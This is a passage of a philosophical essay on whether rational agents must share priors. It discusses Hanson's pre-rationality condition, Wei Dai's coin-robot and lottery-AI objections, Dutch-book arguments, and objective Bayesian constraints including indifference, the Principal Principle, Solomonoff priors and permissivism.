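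This seems to me the best case for the view that coherence is enough, and it is quite a good one. Its weakness is that the same reasoning would allow the robot to keep a prior of 0.99, or 0.01, that came from the same toss. A subjective Bayesian can accept this and still call such a prior silly, meaning only that they would not bet that way themselves. Demski agrees that the robot breaks no law of probability and may be unable to reason its way out, but he still thinks something is wrong with its position.

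### Does the condition presuppose a rational creator?

Dai first thought the programmer might be at fault. If the programmer had installed the same prior however B landed, the robot could easily have been pre-rational, and perhaps it was irrational of the programmer to do anything else. One commenter agreed, saying that nobody who wanted a robot to have accurate beliefs would program it this way. But Dai saw that blaming the programmer doesn't solve the problem for people, whose priors depend partly on genes that evolution selected, or for the AIs people build, which will inherit some of the same randomness from their makers.

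In his second post, Dai argued that a rational creator would have given us pre-rational priors. We don't have them, which he took as good reason to think that no rational creator made us. Evolution made us, and it is not a rational process. Demski reads Dai as making a stronger claim, that an agent can be pre-rational only if it believes that the process that created it was rational. Many agents have no reason to believe this, and the robot has reason to deny it.

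Hanson did not see the connection. He answered that the point was to take account of the information in how you were created, whether or not your creator was rational. Demski thinks Dai's interpretation is easy to find in the mathematics, but that Dai was arguing against a position Hanson wasn't quite defending. Hanson claimed that someone who knows chance produced their prior can't both admit that it is arbitrary and keep it. He never claimed that people must regard their inherited priors as rational.

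The condition requires a correlation between priors and facts, and a rational creator is only one possible cause of that correlation. Suppose a magnet under the programmer's table pulls both coins toward the same side, so that A lands heads 60% of the time when B lands heads and 40% of the time when B lands tails. The programmer knows nothing about the magnet. A robot that learned about it could satisfy the condition with either prior, even though its prior didn't come from anyone's reasoning. Now suppose a perfectly rational programmer installs the optimistic prior because optimistic robots sell better. That robot can't satisfy the condition if it believes that with different customers it would have received the pessimistic prior and that customers' tastes don't affect coins.

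Dai's objection still holds after that correction. The condition fits the robot's beliefs only if the robot's origin tracked the truth, and the robot knows that it did not. Hanson can accept this and would conclude that the robot should change its prior, while Dai concludes that something is wrong with the condition. Most of their disagreement arises because the condition equates two sets of probabilities without specifying which set should change.

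### Hanson's repair and Dai's reply

Hanson said that an agent should change its prior when it doesn't fit a consistent and reasonable pre-prior. In the comments on Dai's first post, he pointed out that almost everything we know about rationality takes the form of constraints, such as the rule that probabilities sum to one. If you find that you no longer satisfy a constraint, the obvious plan is to move your beliefs to where they would have been without the error. The agent should therefore change its prior to whatever the condition implies, treating the old prior as "just a label", a fact about which option nature picked, and ignoring the probabilities inside it.

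Dai tried this on the optimistic robot. When the robot conditions its pre-prior on having received the prior labelled "optimistic", it gets 0.6, the prior it already had. So according to its pre-prior, its actual prior is fine. The condition fails because of the other prior, the one the programmer would have installed if B had landed tails, and the robot can't repair that prior because it was never installed. A pessimistic robot that constructed its pre-prior in the same way would get 0.4 back and find fault only with the optimistic prior. Dai asked Hanson whether he could formalize the proposal.

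Hanson's repair works if the pre-prior's probability for coin A is set independently of the robot's existing beliefs. If the pre-prior gives heads 0.5, conditioning on either label leaves it at 0.5, and both robots adopt that value. The optimistic robot's pre-prior gave 0.6 only because the robot filled it in from its existing beliefs. Hanson's plan requires a reasonable pre-prior, and he could object that one copied from the prior being tested isn't reasonable. But he would then need to explain what makes a pre-prior reasonable, which the pre-rationality condition doesn't do. A person can get 0.5 from long experience with coins, but the robot has no experience. An agent that could already tell which pre-priors were reasonable could have applied the same test to its prior.

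Dai raised the problem again, more generally, in his second post. Under expected utility theory, agents should act as if they were maximising expected utility, but the theory doesn't include a way for an agent that lacks a prior and a utility function to acquire them. He allowed that such gaps might not be fatal to either theory, but was troubled that people had worked so much more on defining rationality than on how to become rational. He also suggested that the two possible robots might coordinate on 0.5.

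Hanson responded to this complaint in 2018, in a comment on Demski's post. He wrote that an algorithm for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask for all at once, but that researchers can collect constraints one by one in the meantime, and that his paper might add one. Demski replied that Dai had asked for much less. Dai's robot already satisfies every standard Bayesian requirement, so the question is only whether anything could motivate it to become pre-rational or, failing that, what advice we could give it on how to do so.

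Demski compares pre-rationality to Nash equilibrium in game theory, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. When John Nash proposed the idea, it would have been unfair to demand that he also explain how players reach one. Later work suggested that they often have great difficulty doing so, and that correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices can depend on related signals, are easier to reach. Demski takes this as a sign that the assumptions behind Nash equilibrium are too demanding. He thinks Hanson deserves the same patience as Nash, but that if nobody ever finds a way for agents to become pre-rational, this will eventually count against the condition.

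That seems fair to both sides, though it leaves the optimistic robot with nothing to do for now. A subjective Bayesian will say this is because the robot's prior doesn't need correcting.

### The lottery robots

A second example from the comments on Dai's first post challenges Hanson's view without relying on symmetry. A lottery awards kits for building AIs, and each ticket has three digits, so its chance of winning is 1 in 1,000. Riana, who is sensible, wins a kit and builds an AI that gives every lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance and treats her win as irrelevant to those odds. If the draw had gone differently, the kit would have gone to Sally, who is superstitious and believes that tickets are luckier in her hands. Sally's AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance.

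Riana's AI knows all this. The commenter who proposed the example thought it quite rational for her AI to dismiss the AI that Sally would have built as simply mistaken. But the condition doesn't allow this, because it requires the pre-prior to give Sally's next ticket a 1/10 chance given that Sally won the kit. To be pre-rational, Riana's AI would have to adopt part of Sally's superstition and believe that one lucky draw would have made Sally's next ticket a hundred times more likely to win.

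Hanson conceded that someone who reasonably believes a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs is not pre-rational as he defined it. He explained that his main purpose was to support the narrower claim that people who aren't crazy, and who commonly believe this of one another, will not agree to disagree. People often object that sane people can have different priors, and he wrote the paper to rebut that objection.

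This is a large concession, because the condition as Hanson wrote it applies to every prior that the pre-agent thinks possible. Almost any agent can imagine an origin that would have left it deluded, such as the commenter's example of being born in the Dark Ages. If the condition excludes such cases, it applies only among priors that are already sane, and someone has to decide which those are. The optimistic robot might then dismiss the pessimistic prior by classifying it as crazy.

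However, it would have trouble justifying this. Riana's AI can explain what is wrong with Sally's without mentioning its own prior, by pointing out that there are a thousand tickets and that nothing about Sally affects the draw. The optimistic robot can say only that 0.4 is too low, which it believes because its own prior gives 0.6. Dai also noticed that neither coin robot would defer to the other, whereas a medieval version of you might agree that the present version is more rational, much as you might defer to a better-informed future self.

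The lottery example is also awkward for subjective Bayesians. Sally's AI can be perfectly coherent, condition on every draw it sees, and still think that Riana's AI doesn't understand luck. If coherence is enough, the two AIs are equally rational, and our strong feeling that Riana's is better expresses only our own prior. Dai didn't want to leave it there. He read the commenter as saying that it is unsatisfactory just to call both AIs non-pre-rational, and that we need some way to conclude that Riana's is rational and Sally's isn't. Neither coherence nor pre-rationality gives us one. The number of tickets does, but only if we add a rule about how probabilities should follow known chances, which coherence doesn't supply.

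### Can a pre-prior bind an agent that has none?

Demski's worry that no real agent has a pre-prior also applies to the robot, which has one only because Dai supplied it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* considers two ways to understand pre-priors.

One possibility is that theorists construct the pre-prior. They extrapolate from the agent's actual beliefs to what it might plausibly have believed before it had them, and use the result to state the pre-rationality condition for that agent. But as Demski notes, nobody uses a pre-prior to make decisions, and if the robot's extrapolated pre-prior doesn't match its prior, the robot can reply that the mismatch is between its beliefs and somebody else's theory.

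The other is that the pre-prior records beliefs the agent really has about how the world would have been if its prior had been different. Demski finds this less objectionable, but he thinks it makes the condition depend on difficult questions about counterfactual reasoning, and he doubts that it is the right way to formalise the idea. For the coin robot, though, the counterfactual is easy. The robot can believe that if B had landed tails, A would have had the same chance of heads. Its ordinary prior can include that belief, as a probability for A given that B lands tails, until the robot learns how B landed.

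Understood this way, the pre-prior exists, but the robot need not satisfy the condition. The robot's belief about coin A in the tails case is 0.6, and it knows that the pessimistic robot would have believed 0.4. These are consistent, because the first is an opinion about a coin and the second is an opinion about another robot's opinion. Hanson's equation requires them to agree, and a subjective Bayesian rejects this requirement. In the same way, a person can believe that they would have thought smoking harmless if they had grown up in 1900, and also believe that smoking would have been just as harmful.

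Demski doesn't consider this conclusive, and describes himself as conflicted about whether the condition is a real constraint on rationality. He remains interested because people do respond to Hanson's argument. Most of us feel some pressure to reconsider a belief when we learn that we hold it by genetic accident, even though we have no more of a pre-prior than the robot does. If an argument about pre-priors influences agents without them, something in it may be worth saving, even if Hanson's equation is not the right way to express it.

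### Can a bookmaker exploit the robot?

One commenter on Dai's first post thought a much simpler argument would settle the dispute. He wrote that an agent whose prior doesn't fit its beliefs about where the prior came from has inconsistent beliefs about the world, and that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it. If he was right, coherence would already require pre-rationality, and subjective Bayesians, who accept coherence, would have to accept Hanson's condition too.

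The standard argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out, applies to agents whose degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability. The robot's beliefs satisfy those axioms. Its probabilities for the four outcomes are positive and sum to 1, and every bet priced to match them has an expected value of zero. A package of such bets can't lose money in all four outcomes, because its expected value would then be negative.

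A bookmaker who knows that coin A is fair can expect to profit by selling the optimistic robot 59-cent tickets that are worth 50 cents on average. This doesn't help the commenter, because the robot might win and the bookmaker is profiting from better information. Rabinowicz, in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes arguments of this type as showing that a bookie "who doesn't know more than the agent herself" can exploit her and guarantee her a loss. If the bookie were allowed to know more, being wrong about anything would count as irrational.

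The commenter's claim is true if someone can bet before coin B lands. Suppose the pre-agent could bet at the prices in the optimistic robot's pre-prior. A bookmaker sells it two tickets.

- For 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A lands heads, with a full refund if B lands heads.
- For 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if B lands tails.

If B lands heads, the pre-agent gets its 60 cents back and loses 5 cents on the other ticket. If B lands tails, it gains 5 cents on that ticket, but the programmer installs the pessimistic prior. The pessimistic robot values the first ticket at only 40 cents and sells it back to the bookmaker at that price, losing 20 cents. The overall loss is 5 cents if B lands heads and 15 cents if it lands tails, and the bookmaker needed no information about either coin beyond what the pre-agent had.

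But the pre-agent can't buy tickets, because it doesn't exist. The robot makes its first bet after it has its prior, and by then it knows how B landed. Nobody can sell the optimistic robot a ticket on B, and that robot will never price coin A at 0.4. Each possible robot always bets at one set of consistent prices. The sure loss falls on a combination of the pre-agent and a robot that might have existed, and neither is the robot Hanson wants to criticise.

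The programmer could stand in for the pre-agent. If the programmer also gives coin A a 0.6 chance of heads, the programmer could buy the two tickets before tossing coin B, and the robot could then sell the first one back. Between them they would lose money for certain. But Hanson himself points out in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off* (2001) that the arguments about exploitation apply just as well to any group of agents that doesn't behave like a single rational mind, and nobody seems to worry much about it in groups. A programmer and a robot who disagree are a group, and the bookmaker's profit gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

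The verdict would be different for a robot that already existed when B was tossed. If it began the day at 0.6 and knew that the programmer would rewrite it to 0.4 that evening if B landed tails, it could buy both tickets in the morning and sell one back at night. Philosophers call a series of bets spread over time like this a Dutch strategy, and they disagree about what it shows. David Christensen and others argue that it is more like a disagreement between two equally competent people than a Dutch book, and that it should not count against an agent's rationality. Miller (2022) replies in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* that Dutch books, Dutch strategies and such disagreements can all arise only where an agent fails to correct a fault that has changed one of its values arbitrarily, so there is no principled reason to forbid only Dutch books.

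Miller's description fits the rewritten robot very well, since a coin toss overwrote a number the robot already had. It fits Dai's robot less well, because coin B set that robot's first number. There was no earlier value to corrupt or restore.

None of this proves that the robot is rational. Demski calls Dutch-book arguments misleading because they suggest that avoiding guaranteed losses is the only reason to have coherent beliefs. If it were, we could ignore coherence whenever nobody was offering bets. The robot could have a flaw that no bookmaker can exploit. But the commenter promised a proof from premises that subjective Bayesians already accept, and that proof doesn't work for a robot that has had only one prior.

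### If beliefs, why not values?

Dai raises a different objection in his second post. If we should reason as if we were pre-agents who had learned which priors we got, then it seems we should also *act* as if we were pre-agents who had learned which utility functions we got. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it, and ours depend on genes and upbringing at least as much as our priors do. Dai thought it would follow that everyone should have the same utility function, or at least values much less individual than people actually have. He offered this as a reductio ad absurdum, unless someone could explain why the reasoning applies to beliefs but not to values.

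Hanson replied that a proof for utility functions like his proof for priors would be very interesting, and Dai sketched one. In Dai's sketch, an agent is "extended-pre-rational" if every version of it that might have existed has the beliefs and values that a pre-agent would have after learning which prior and utility function that version received. Learning facts changes an agent's probabilities but not its utility function. So the pre-agent keeps the same utility function whatever it learns, and every possible version of the agent must share it.

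If the definition is acceptable, the sketch gives a stronger result than Hanson's. Hanson needs an empirical premise about symmetric origins to get from his condition to common priors, because his condition allows different priors if they are correlated with the facts. Dai needs no such premise, since there are no facts for a utility function to be correlated with. The conclusion that agents must share a utility function may be less absurd than it sounds. A pre-agent could want whichever agent it becomes to eat the fruit that agent enjoys. One version would then eat apples and another pears, but both would have the same utility function over complete outcomes, which include who enjoys what. Differences in taste could survive in this form, but not deeper disagreements, such as whether the suffering of animals matters at all.

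Hanson didn't dispute the logic. He said one can define such a condition, but it is far less clear why anyone should satisfy it. Beliefs are about the world, so you don't want them to change when only you change, whereas values are about you, so it seems reasonable for them to change when you do. Demski has a similar intuition. He thinks it reasonable to do something like averaging your beliefs with someone else's when you discover that only genetic chance separates them, but not to average your values, although he admits that the distinction between beliefs and values is somewhat fuzzy.

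Dai challenged the distinction. People's beliefs do change when only the people themselves have changed. The usual theory counts that as irrational, but it also counts changes in values as irrational, since they lead a person to make conflicting decisions at different times. Hanson answered that economists accept preferences that vary with context, including time. One person can want different things on different days without being irrational, just as two people can. One commenter in the thread objected that if people could easily bind their future selves to their present preferences, and had no direct objection to doing so, it would be irrational not to. Another asked whether people should treat their future selves as slaves. A commenter later argued that even concern for one's future selves can't justify conflicting preferences, because some compromise should leave all the selves better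 off.

The more serious difficulty is that an agent's choices alone don't let us separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose the optimistic robot must choose between two acts whose payoffs, measured in utility, depend on coin A. It can reach its choice by giving heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.4. A second robot gives each side 0.5 but cares more about what happens if the coin lands heads, so it multiplies payoffs on heads by 1.2 and payoffs on tails by 0.8, and makes the same choice.

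| | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected utility at 0.6 and 0.4 | At 0.5 and 0.5, payoffs scaled | At 0.5 and 0.5, payoffs unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 10 | 15 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12.5 |
| Second act | 16 | 7 | 9.6 + 2.8 = 12.4 | 9.6 + 2.8 = 12.4 | 11.5 |

The first two robots choose the second act, and a robot with even odds and unscaled payoffs chooses the first. Since 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the first two give every possible act the same expected utility, so they would agree on any other choice too. They will still agree after they learn something about the coin, because conditioning removes the same outcomes from both calculations and rescales what remains.

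Suppose coin B decides which of these to install. A robot with the bias written into its probabilities violates Hanson's condition, while a robot with the same bias written into its payoffs does not, even though the two always make identical choices. Hanson knew about this equivalence. He told Dai that he assigns patterns of choice to the utility function if they come from changes in the agent, and to the probabilities if they come from changes in what the agent believes about the world. Dai agreed that the objective and subjective parts of an agent's preferences should be separated. He suspected that the division was not the one between the prior and the utility function, but he called this little more than a vague idea.

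For a coin, Hanson's way of separating beliefs from values is easy to defend. Hardly anyone cares more about money when a coin lands heads, so a robot that acts as if heads were more likely almost certainly believes it. The drunk programmer's AI is a harder case, because its setting affects how it acts with respect to whole worlds, pleasant or terrible, and an agent might well care more about what it achieves in one kind of world than in the other. If the AI neglects precautions against catastrophe, it may expect a pleasant world, or it may think that little it does in a ruined one would matter. Hanson's condition applies only to the first attitude, and the AI's choices would not show which one the programmer had installed.

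## The view that reason narrows the starting prior

Objective Bayesians object to the AI's +70 no matter how the programmer chose it, because they think some coherent priors are irrational before any evidence arrives. A series of coin tosses shows why many people agree.

Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin and spreads its probability evenly over every possible sequence of 101 tosses. The first 100 tosses all land heads. Conditioning on them leaves two sequences, one ending in heads and one ending in tails. These are still equally probable, so the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the last toss. With an even prior over a longer series, it would do the same after a million heads.

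Now suppose the agent instead spreads its probability evenly over the coin's possible biases, from a coin that never lands heads to one that always does. A coin that lands heads with probability *p* will do so 100 times in a row with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. After 100 heads, the agent's probability for another is therefore

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{101}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{100}\,dp} = \frac{1/102}{1/101} = \frac{101}{102}$$

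This follows a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Both priors are coherent, but the first agent can watch the coin forever without learning anything about the next toss. It is hard to believe that its prior is as rational as Laplace's.

In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) describe a graduate student with the same problem, who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he conditions on the result and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be delusional. The economists conclude that rational belief requires more than consistency, and that their profession went wrong by treating beliefs like tastes. For example, reason rules out believing that smoking is harmless, even though it can't tell you whether to like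 the smell of tobacco.

### Ruling out certainty

The student's certainty suggests a constraint called regularity, which requires a probability above zero for every claim that is logically consistent with the agent's evidence. If an agent gives a claim probability zero, conditioning can only rescale the zero, so no evidence will ever raise it.

Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, argues that this rule is either too strong or too weak. If probabilities are ordinary real numbers, it is too strong because it excludes Laplace's prior, which statisticians use routinely. That prior spreads probability evenly over the possible biases, so each range of biases has a probability equal to its length, and a single exact bias, such as 0.5, has probability zero.

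One could avoid this by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every positive real number. But then an agent could satisfy regularity by giving "all ravens are black" an infinitesimal probability, and a probability of about 1/2ⁿ to the claim that the *n*th raven will be the first exception. After *n* black ravens, the possible later exceptions still have a total probability of about 1/2ⁿ, which is infinitely larger than an infinitesimal. However many black ravens the agent sees, it won't become confident that all ravens are black.

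Regularity also excludes very little. The student could satisfy it by lowering his confidence to 0.999999. The prior that spreads its probability evenly over all sequences of 101 tosses satisfies it too.

### Following known chances

The lottery robots example shows why we need a rule about known chances. The philosopher David Lewis proposed one, the Principal Principle, under which an agent's initial probability for an event, given that the event's objective chance is *x*, should be *x*. If Sally's AI accepts that her next ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning but still gives a win a probability of 1/10, its prior is irrational. However, the AI could avoid this criticism by believing that Sally's luck changes the chance itself.

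The principle can also make it possible to learn from experience. *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (Pettigrew 2021) gives the example of an urn that contains either one green ball and three purple ones, or three green and one purple. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. With two possible urns and two possible colours on each draw, there are eight possibilities. An agent that gives each a probability of 1/8 learns nothing about the urn from a green first ball, and still gives green a probability of 1/2 on the second draw. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced this problem when he tried to identify a uniquely rational prior.

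The Principal Principle requires the agent to give green a probability of 1/4 if the urn is mostly purple and 3/4 if it is mostly green. An agent that starts with a probability of 1/2 for each possibility raises its probability that the urn is mostly green to 3/4 when it sees a green ball. Its probability that the second draw will be green rises from 1/2 to 5/8.

But the principle doesn't specify how likely the agent should think each urn is. An agent that starts 99% confident in the mostly purple urn will still be about 97% confident after drawing a green ball, and it satisfies the principle just as well.

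The same gap affects Dai's coin robot. A probability of 0.6 for heads could come from certainty that the chance is 0.6, or from thinking it 60% likely that the coin has two heads and 40% likely that it has two tails. The principle allows both. If the robot learned that coin A's chance of heads is 1/2, the principle would require it to move to 0.5, but learning how coin B landed gives it no such information.

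### Spreading probability evenly

The principle of indifference, the objective Bayesians' rule of spreading probability evenly, could fill this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its aim as freedom from bias. The principle would give each urn a probability of 1/2 and move both coin robots' probabilities to 0.5.

The difficulty is that there is more than one way to list the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and you know nothing else about them. If you spread your probability evenly over the length of the side, the next cube has a 1/2 chance of having a side of 1 cm or less. But you could equally well spread it over the volume, which can be up to 8 cubic centimetres. A cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, so the chance of getting a cube that small or smaller is now 1/8. Both answers are for the same event, so you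 can't coherently give both.

The two coin priors raise the same difficulty, because the principle of indifference can justify both. Spreading probability evenly over sequences of flips gives the prior that can't learn, while spreading it evenly over the coin's possible biases gives the one that can.

A possible solution is to assign equal probability to the finest possibilities that the agent can describe. Pettigrew once defended this rule and illustrates it with his six-year-old godson, who knew only that Joe, Donald and Jo were running for president. The rule gives each candidate 1/3, whereas a child who first divided the possibilities into "Joe wins" and "Joe loses" might give Joe 1/2. Pettigrew now rejects the rule. It makes the rational prior depend on which concepts the agent has. In the coin example, the finest possibilities are the individual sequences, and giving them equal probability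 produces the prior that prevents the agent from learning.

Gilboa and colleagues think indifference is convincing only in special cases, where a physical mechanism is symmetric, as with a roulette wheel, or where an even spread emerges as one divides the possibilities ever more finely. A Martian who knows nothing about wars on Earth has neither reason to give the next war a 50% chance. They think the Martian should admit ignorance.

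Their other example compares a coin you have tossed 1,000 times, getting 500 heads, with a stranger's coin you have never seen tossed. You might give heads a probability of 1/2 for both, but the two judgments feel very different. A Bayesian can partly explain this by how each probability would change with new tosses. If you started with Laplace's prior for both coins, updated on the 1,000 tosses, and then saw each coin land heads ten times in a row, you would give the familiar coin a probability of 511/1,012, or about 0.505, of landing heads again, and the stranger's coin 11/12, or about 0.92. But you would still need a reason to start with Laplace's prior, as Gilboa and colleagues foresaw. The prior has to cover any information that could help you choose it, so that information can help you choose only a posterior.

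This is close to Dai's complaint that the theory doesn't help an agent to become rational. One response is to let the agent use a set of priors instead of a single one, and judge each act by its worst expected result under any prior in the set. A robot whose set included probabilities of both 0.4 and 0.6 for heads would pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and the same for one on tails. It would express its ignorance by refusing bets, though someone would still have to choose the set.

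### Preferring simple hypotheses

Scientists usually prefer simple theories to complicated ones that fit the data equally well. Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a prior by treating each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the data. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. "Print heads forever" is a short program, so an agent with this prior will come to expect heads after a long enough run of them.

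The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On most computers "print heads forever" is shorter than "print heads 100 times, then tails forever", but one could build a machine on which it is longer. These machines are universal, meaning that each can run any other's programs through a translator. Changing the machine therefore changes the length of the shortest program for a given sequence by at most a constant, and if a program can generate the sequence, the limit on the number of wrong predictions also changes only by a constant. But that constant can be very large, so the guarantee is of little use to an agent that has to act before it has made that many mistakes.

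For an agent whose actions affect what it sees, the choice of machine can matter forever. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that has a simplicity prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any fixed plan, such as always sitting still. In that example, the prior assigns about 99% probability to a world that behaves normally as long as AIXI sits still, but gives it zero reward forever once it moves.

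As long as AIXI sits still, this world predicts exactly what the ordinary possibilities predict, so AIXI gets no evidence against it. If rewards range from 0 to 1, AIXI expects a reward of less than 0.01 from moving, so it will sit still whenever it expects more than 0.01 from sitting still. The dogmatic prior is still a simplicity prior on a suitably chosen machine, and it gives every computable environment positive probability.

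It would help if some machines were more natural than others. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers requiring the chosen machine to be easy to simulate on a reference machine, but points out that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Solomonoff's prior makes the preference for simplicity precise, but what counts as simple still depends on which machine someone chooses.

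### Starting from what an agent should be able to learn

Lin suggests starting from what an agent should be able to learn and then ruling out the priors that would prevent it. Lin traces the idea to the 1960s and cites a rule that Abner Shimony proposed in 1970. The rule requires that, for every hypothesis under serious consideration, some possible evidence could raise its probability above 1/2.

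This rule is stricter than it looks, because even Laplace's prior can violate it. Both Laplace's prior and the prior that spreads probability evenly over sequences give zero probability to the hypothesis that a coin will land heads every time, however often anyone tosses it. After 100 heads, Laplace's prior gives a probability of 101/(101 + *m*) that the next *m* tosses will all be heads. This is 1/2 for the next 101 tosses and falls towards zero as *m* grows. An agent can satisfy Shimony's rule by reserving 1% of its probability for a coin that always lands heads and using Laplace's prior for the rest. After 100 heads, the agent's probability that the coin always lands heads rises from 1% to about 50.5%.

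Lin also uses a theorem by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman to argue for simplicity without choosing a machine. An agent must estimate an unknown curve from noisy data points, using models made of flat steps. Each model has twice as many steps as the one before. Suppose the agent's prior covers every model fully and meets a standard technical condition. For enough data to make the agent very likely to settle close to the true curve, whatever that curve is, the prior probabilities of successive models must shrink faster than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

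According to Lin, subjective Bayesians permit priors that break this rule, and objective Bayesians require them, because they want to spread probability as evenly as possible over the models. Objective Bayesians could answer that they needn't spread it over these particular models, but they would then be conceding that indifference doesn't determine a prior until someone has decided what to spread the probability over.

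Lin's approach gives the best explanation of what is wrong with a prior that can't learn. It does much less to settle disputes between priors that can learn, such as the priors of the two copies at the bridge. The optimism of the drunk programmer's AI matters mostly where it has few observations, and rules about what an agent will eventually learn don't settle those cases.

### What would make a prior irrational?

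All these constraints need justification. In a short essay, *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* (2008), Wolfgang Schwarz tries to derive them from the aim of having true beliefs. Under some coherent priors, everything you have seen and read about the 2008 US election would be strong evidence that John McCain won. Schwarz would like to say that these priors are irrational because they lead away from the truth.

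But if leading to the truth were enough, the best prior would be certain of every truth before seeing any evidence, and that would be luck or knowledge, not rationality. Schwarz therefore requires a rational prior to favour only what could not easily have turned out otherwise. He must use his own prior to judge this, and he ends up counting a prior as rational to the extent that it matches ours. He calls the position peculiar and would welcome a better one. The optimistic robot had much the same trouble, since it could criticise 0.4 only by relying on its own 0.6.

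### One rational response or several

The uniqueness thesis says that every body of evidence permits exactly one rational belief state. An agent with no evidence would then have only one rational prior, so the common prior assumption would hold for all fully rational agents, whatever they believed about their genes or programmers. Permissivism says that some bodies of evidence permit several rational belief states.

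Pettigrew distinguishes several versions of permissivism. Interpersonal permissivism allows two people with the same evidence to differ, while intrapersonal permissivism also allows one person to choose between different responses. The range of permitted credences may be narrow, from 0.75 to 0.77, or as wide as 0.1 to 0.9. In his example, he and his friends were watching the same counts on the same websites two days after the 2020 US presidential election. Some were almost certain that Joe Biden would win, while others were much less sure. The evidence was mixed, and there seemed to be no privileged way of weighing it.

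One objection to permissivism is that it would let someone switch between permitted beliefs on a whim. Pettigrew replies that someone who does this probably still trusts their old probabilities, which don't support the switch, so permissivists can also call it irrational. He adds that believers in uniqueness need to produce the uniquely rational response, which Carnap and others found very difficult. This demand is reasonable, since every constraint above leaves something for the agent to choose, but it doesn't refute uniqueness. A person can also think that some coherent priors are irrational without thinking that only one is rational.

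### Choosing a prior by attitude to risk

Pettigrew's own case for permissivism starts with an agent that has no probabilities yet and must pick some. He follows the philosopher William James in holding that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that reason doesn't fix the balance between them. Giving heads a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.5 is a small gamble, because it puts the agent closer to the truth if the coin lands heads and further away if it lands tails.

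The agent can't calculate which prior has the highest expected accuracy, because that would require probabilities. Pettigrew instead has the agent assign weights to each prior's best and worst possible results, with more weight on the best if it is more willing to take risks. For the two sides of a coin, an agent that puts no more than half the weight on the best result must give each side a probability of 0.5. If it puts a weight of 0.6 on the best result, it must give one side a probability of 0.6, but it may choose either side. Pettigrew's rule would therefore allow the priors of both of Dai's robots, even if the robots had the same attitude to risk.

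He suspects that some attitudes are too extreme to be rational but knows of no argument that shows where the limit lies. Without a limit, his account permits almost every coherent prior and so differs little from subjective Bayesianism.

The view also has the awkward result that a cautious agent in the urn example must give all eight possibilities equal probability, and so learns nothing from the balls it draws. The agent can adopt the prior that follows the Principal Principle and treats the two urns as equally likely only if it puts at least 9/16 of its weight on the two best of the eight possible results. Pettigrew shows that this prior has higher expected accuracy than the equal-probability prior whichever urn is on the table, when expected accuracy is calculated from the chances of drawing each colour. He still accepts that the equal-probability prior is rational. Anyone who finds this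 implausible has a good reason to make the Principal Principle a separate requirement.

Schwarz proposes a stricter alternative, in which an agent's attitude to risk determines how it measures accuracy, and that measure should ideally leave only one prior. Two agents could then justify having different priors only if their attitudes to risk differed.

### The subjectivist reply

Few philosophers have defended the view that every coherent prior is as good as any other. De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, points out that even Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Richard Jeffrey, the view's supposed founders, did not hold it. Ramsey thought that if we know that one of eight people has a name beginning with A, and have no other relevant information, we should all give each of them a probability of 1/8 of being that person, as the principle of indifference requires.

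De Canson defends the radical view by questioning what it means for a belief to be justified. De Canson asks which probabilities an agent's observation, reasoning and other means of inquiry support, whereas most Bayesians ask which probabilities would be best for representing the world correctly and acting well. By de Canson's standard, someone who has observed nothing about a coin has no support for giving heads a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.99.

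De Canson also doubts that the Principal Principle can help much, since the agent first has to find out what the chances are. Gilboa and colleagues use Henri Poincaré's theorem about roulette wheels to justify equal probabilities for red and black. De Canson argues that such theorems don't make probabilities objective, and so don't show how an observer could discover chances from how a wheel spins.

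De Canson accepts that, on this view, we are never justified in having high rather than low confidence that bread will keep nourishing us, however often it has done so before. The optimistic robot may keep its 0.6, but only because no other number would be better justified. Most people will find this hard to accept, because they are surer that the 100 heads should count for something than they are of any theory of justification. They will therefore want at least some constraint beyond coherence.

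### Two priors and a coin toss

Suppose a coin toss gives one agent a probability of 0.6 for some claim and another agent 0.4, and the agents are otherwise alike in every relevant way. If uniqueness holds, at most one of them has the right prior, and if the right number is 0.5, neither does. A wrong prior is just as wrong if a wise designer chose it as if a coin toss did. An agent that received the right prior by luck has nothing to correct, even if it knows it was lucky. Uniqueness therefore differs from Hanson's constraint, under which an agent can be at fault because of a prior it might have received. Under uniqueness, Riana's AI can also dismiss the AI Sally would have built.

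This doesn't help an agent that can't tell which prior is right. Both agents know that the toss was equally likely to give the right prior to either of them, and each will find its own number more plausible.

If permissivism is true, 0.6 and 0.4 may both be rational, in which case the toss only determined which of two acceptable priors the agent started with. But they may fall outside the permitted range, and no one has shown where that range ends. Even if both priors are acceptable, it is still an open question whether an agent should keep its prior after learning that a coin toss determined it.

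## The view that no belief state need be the prior

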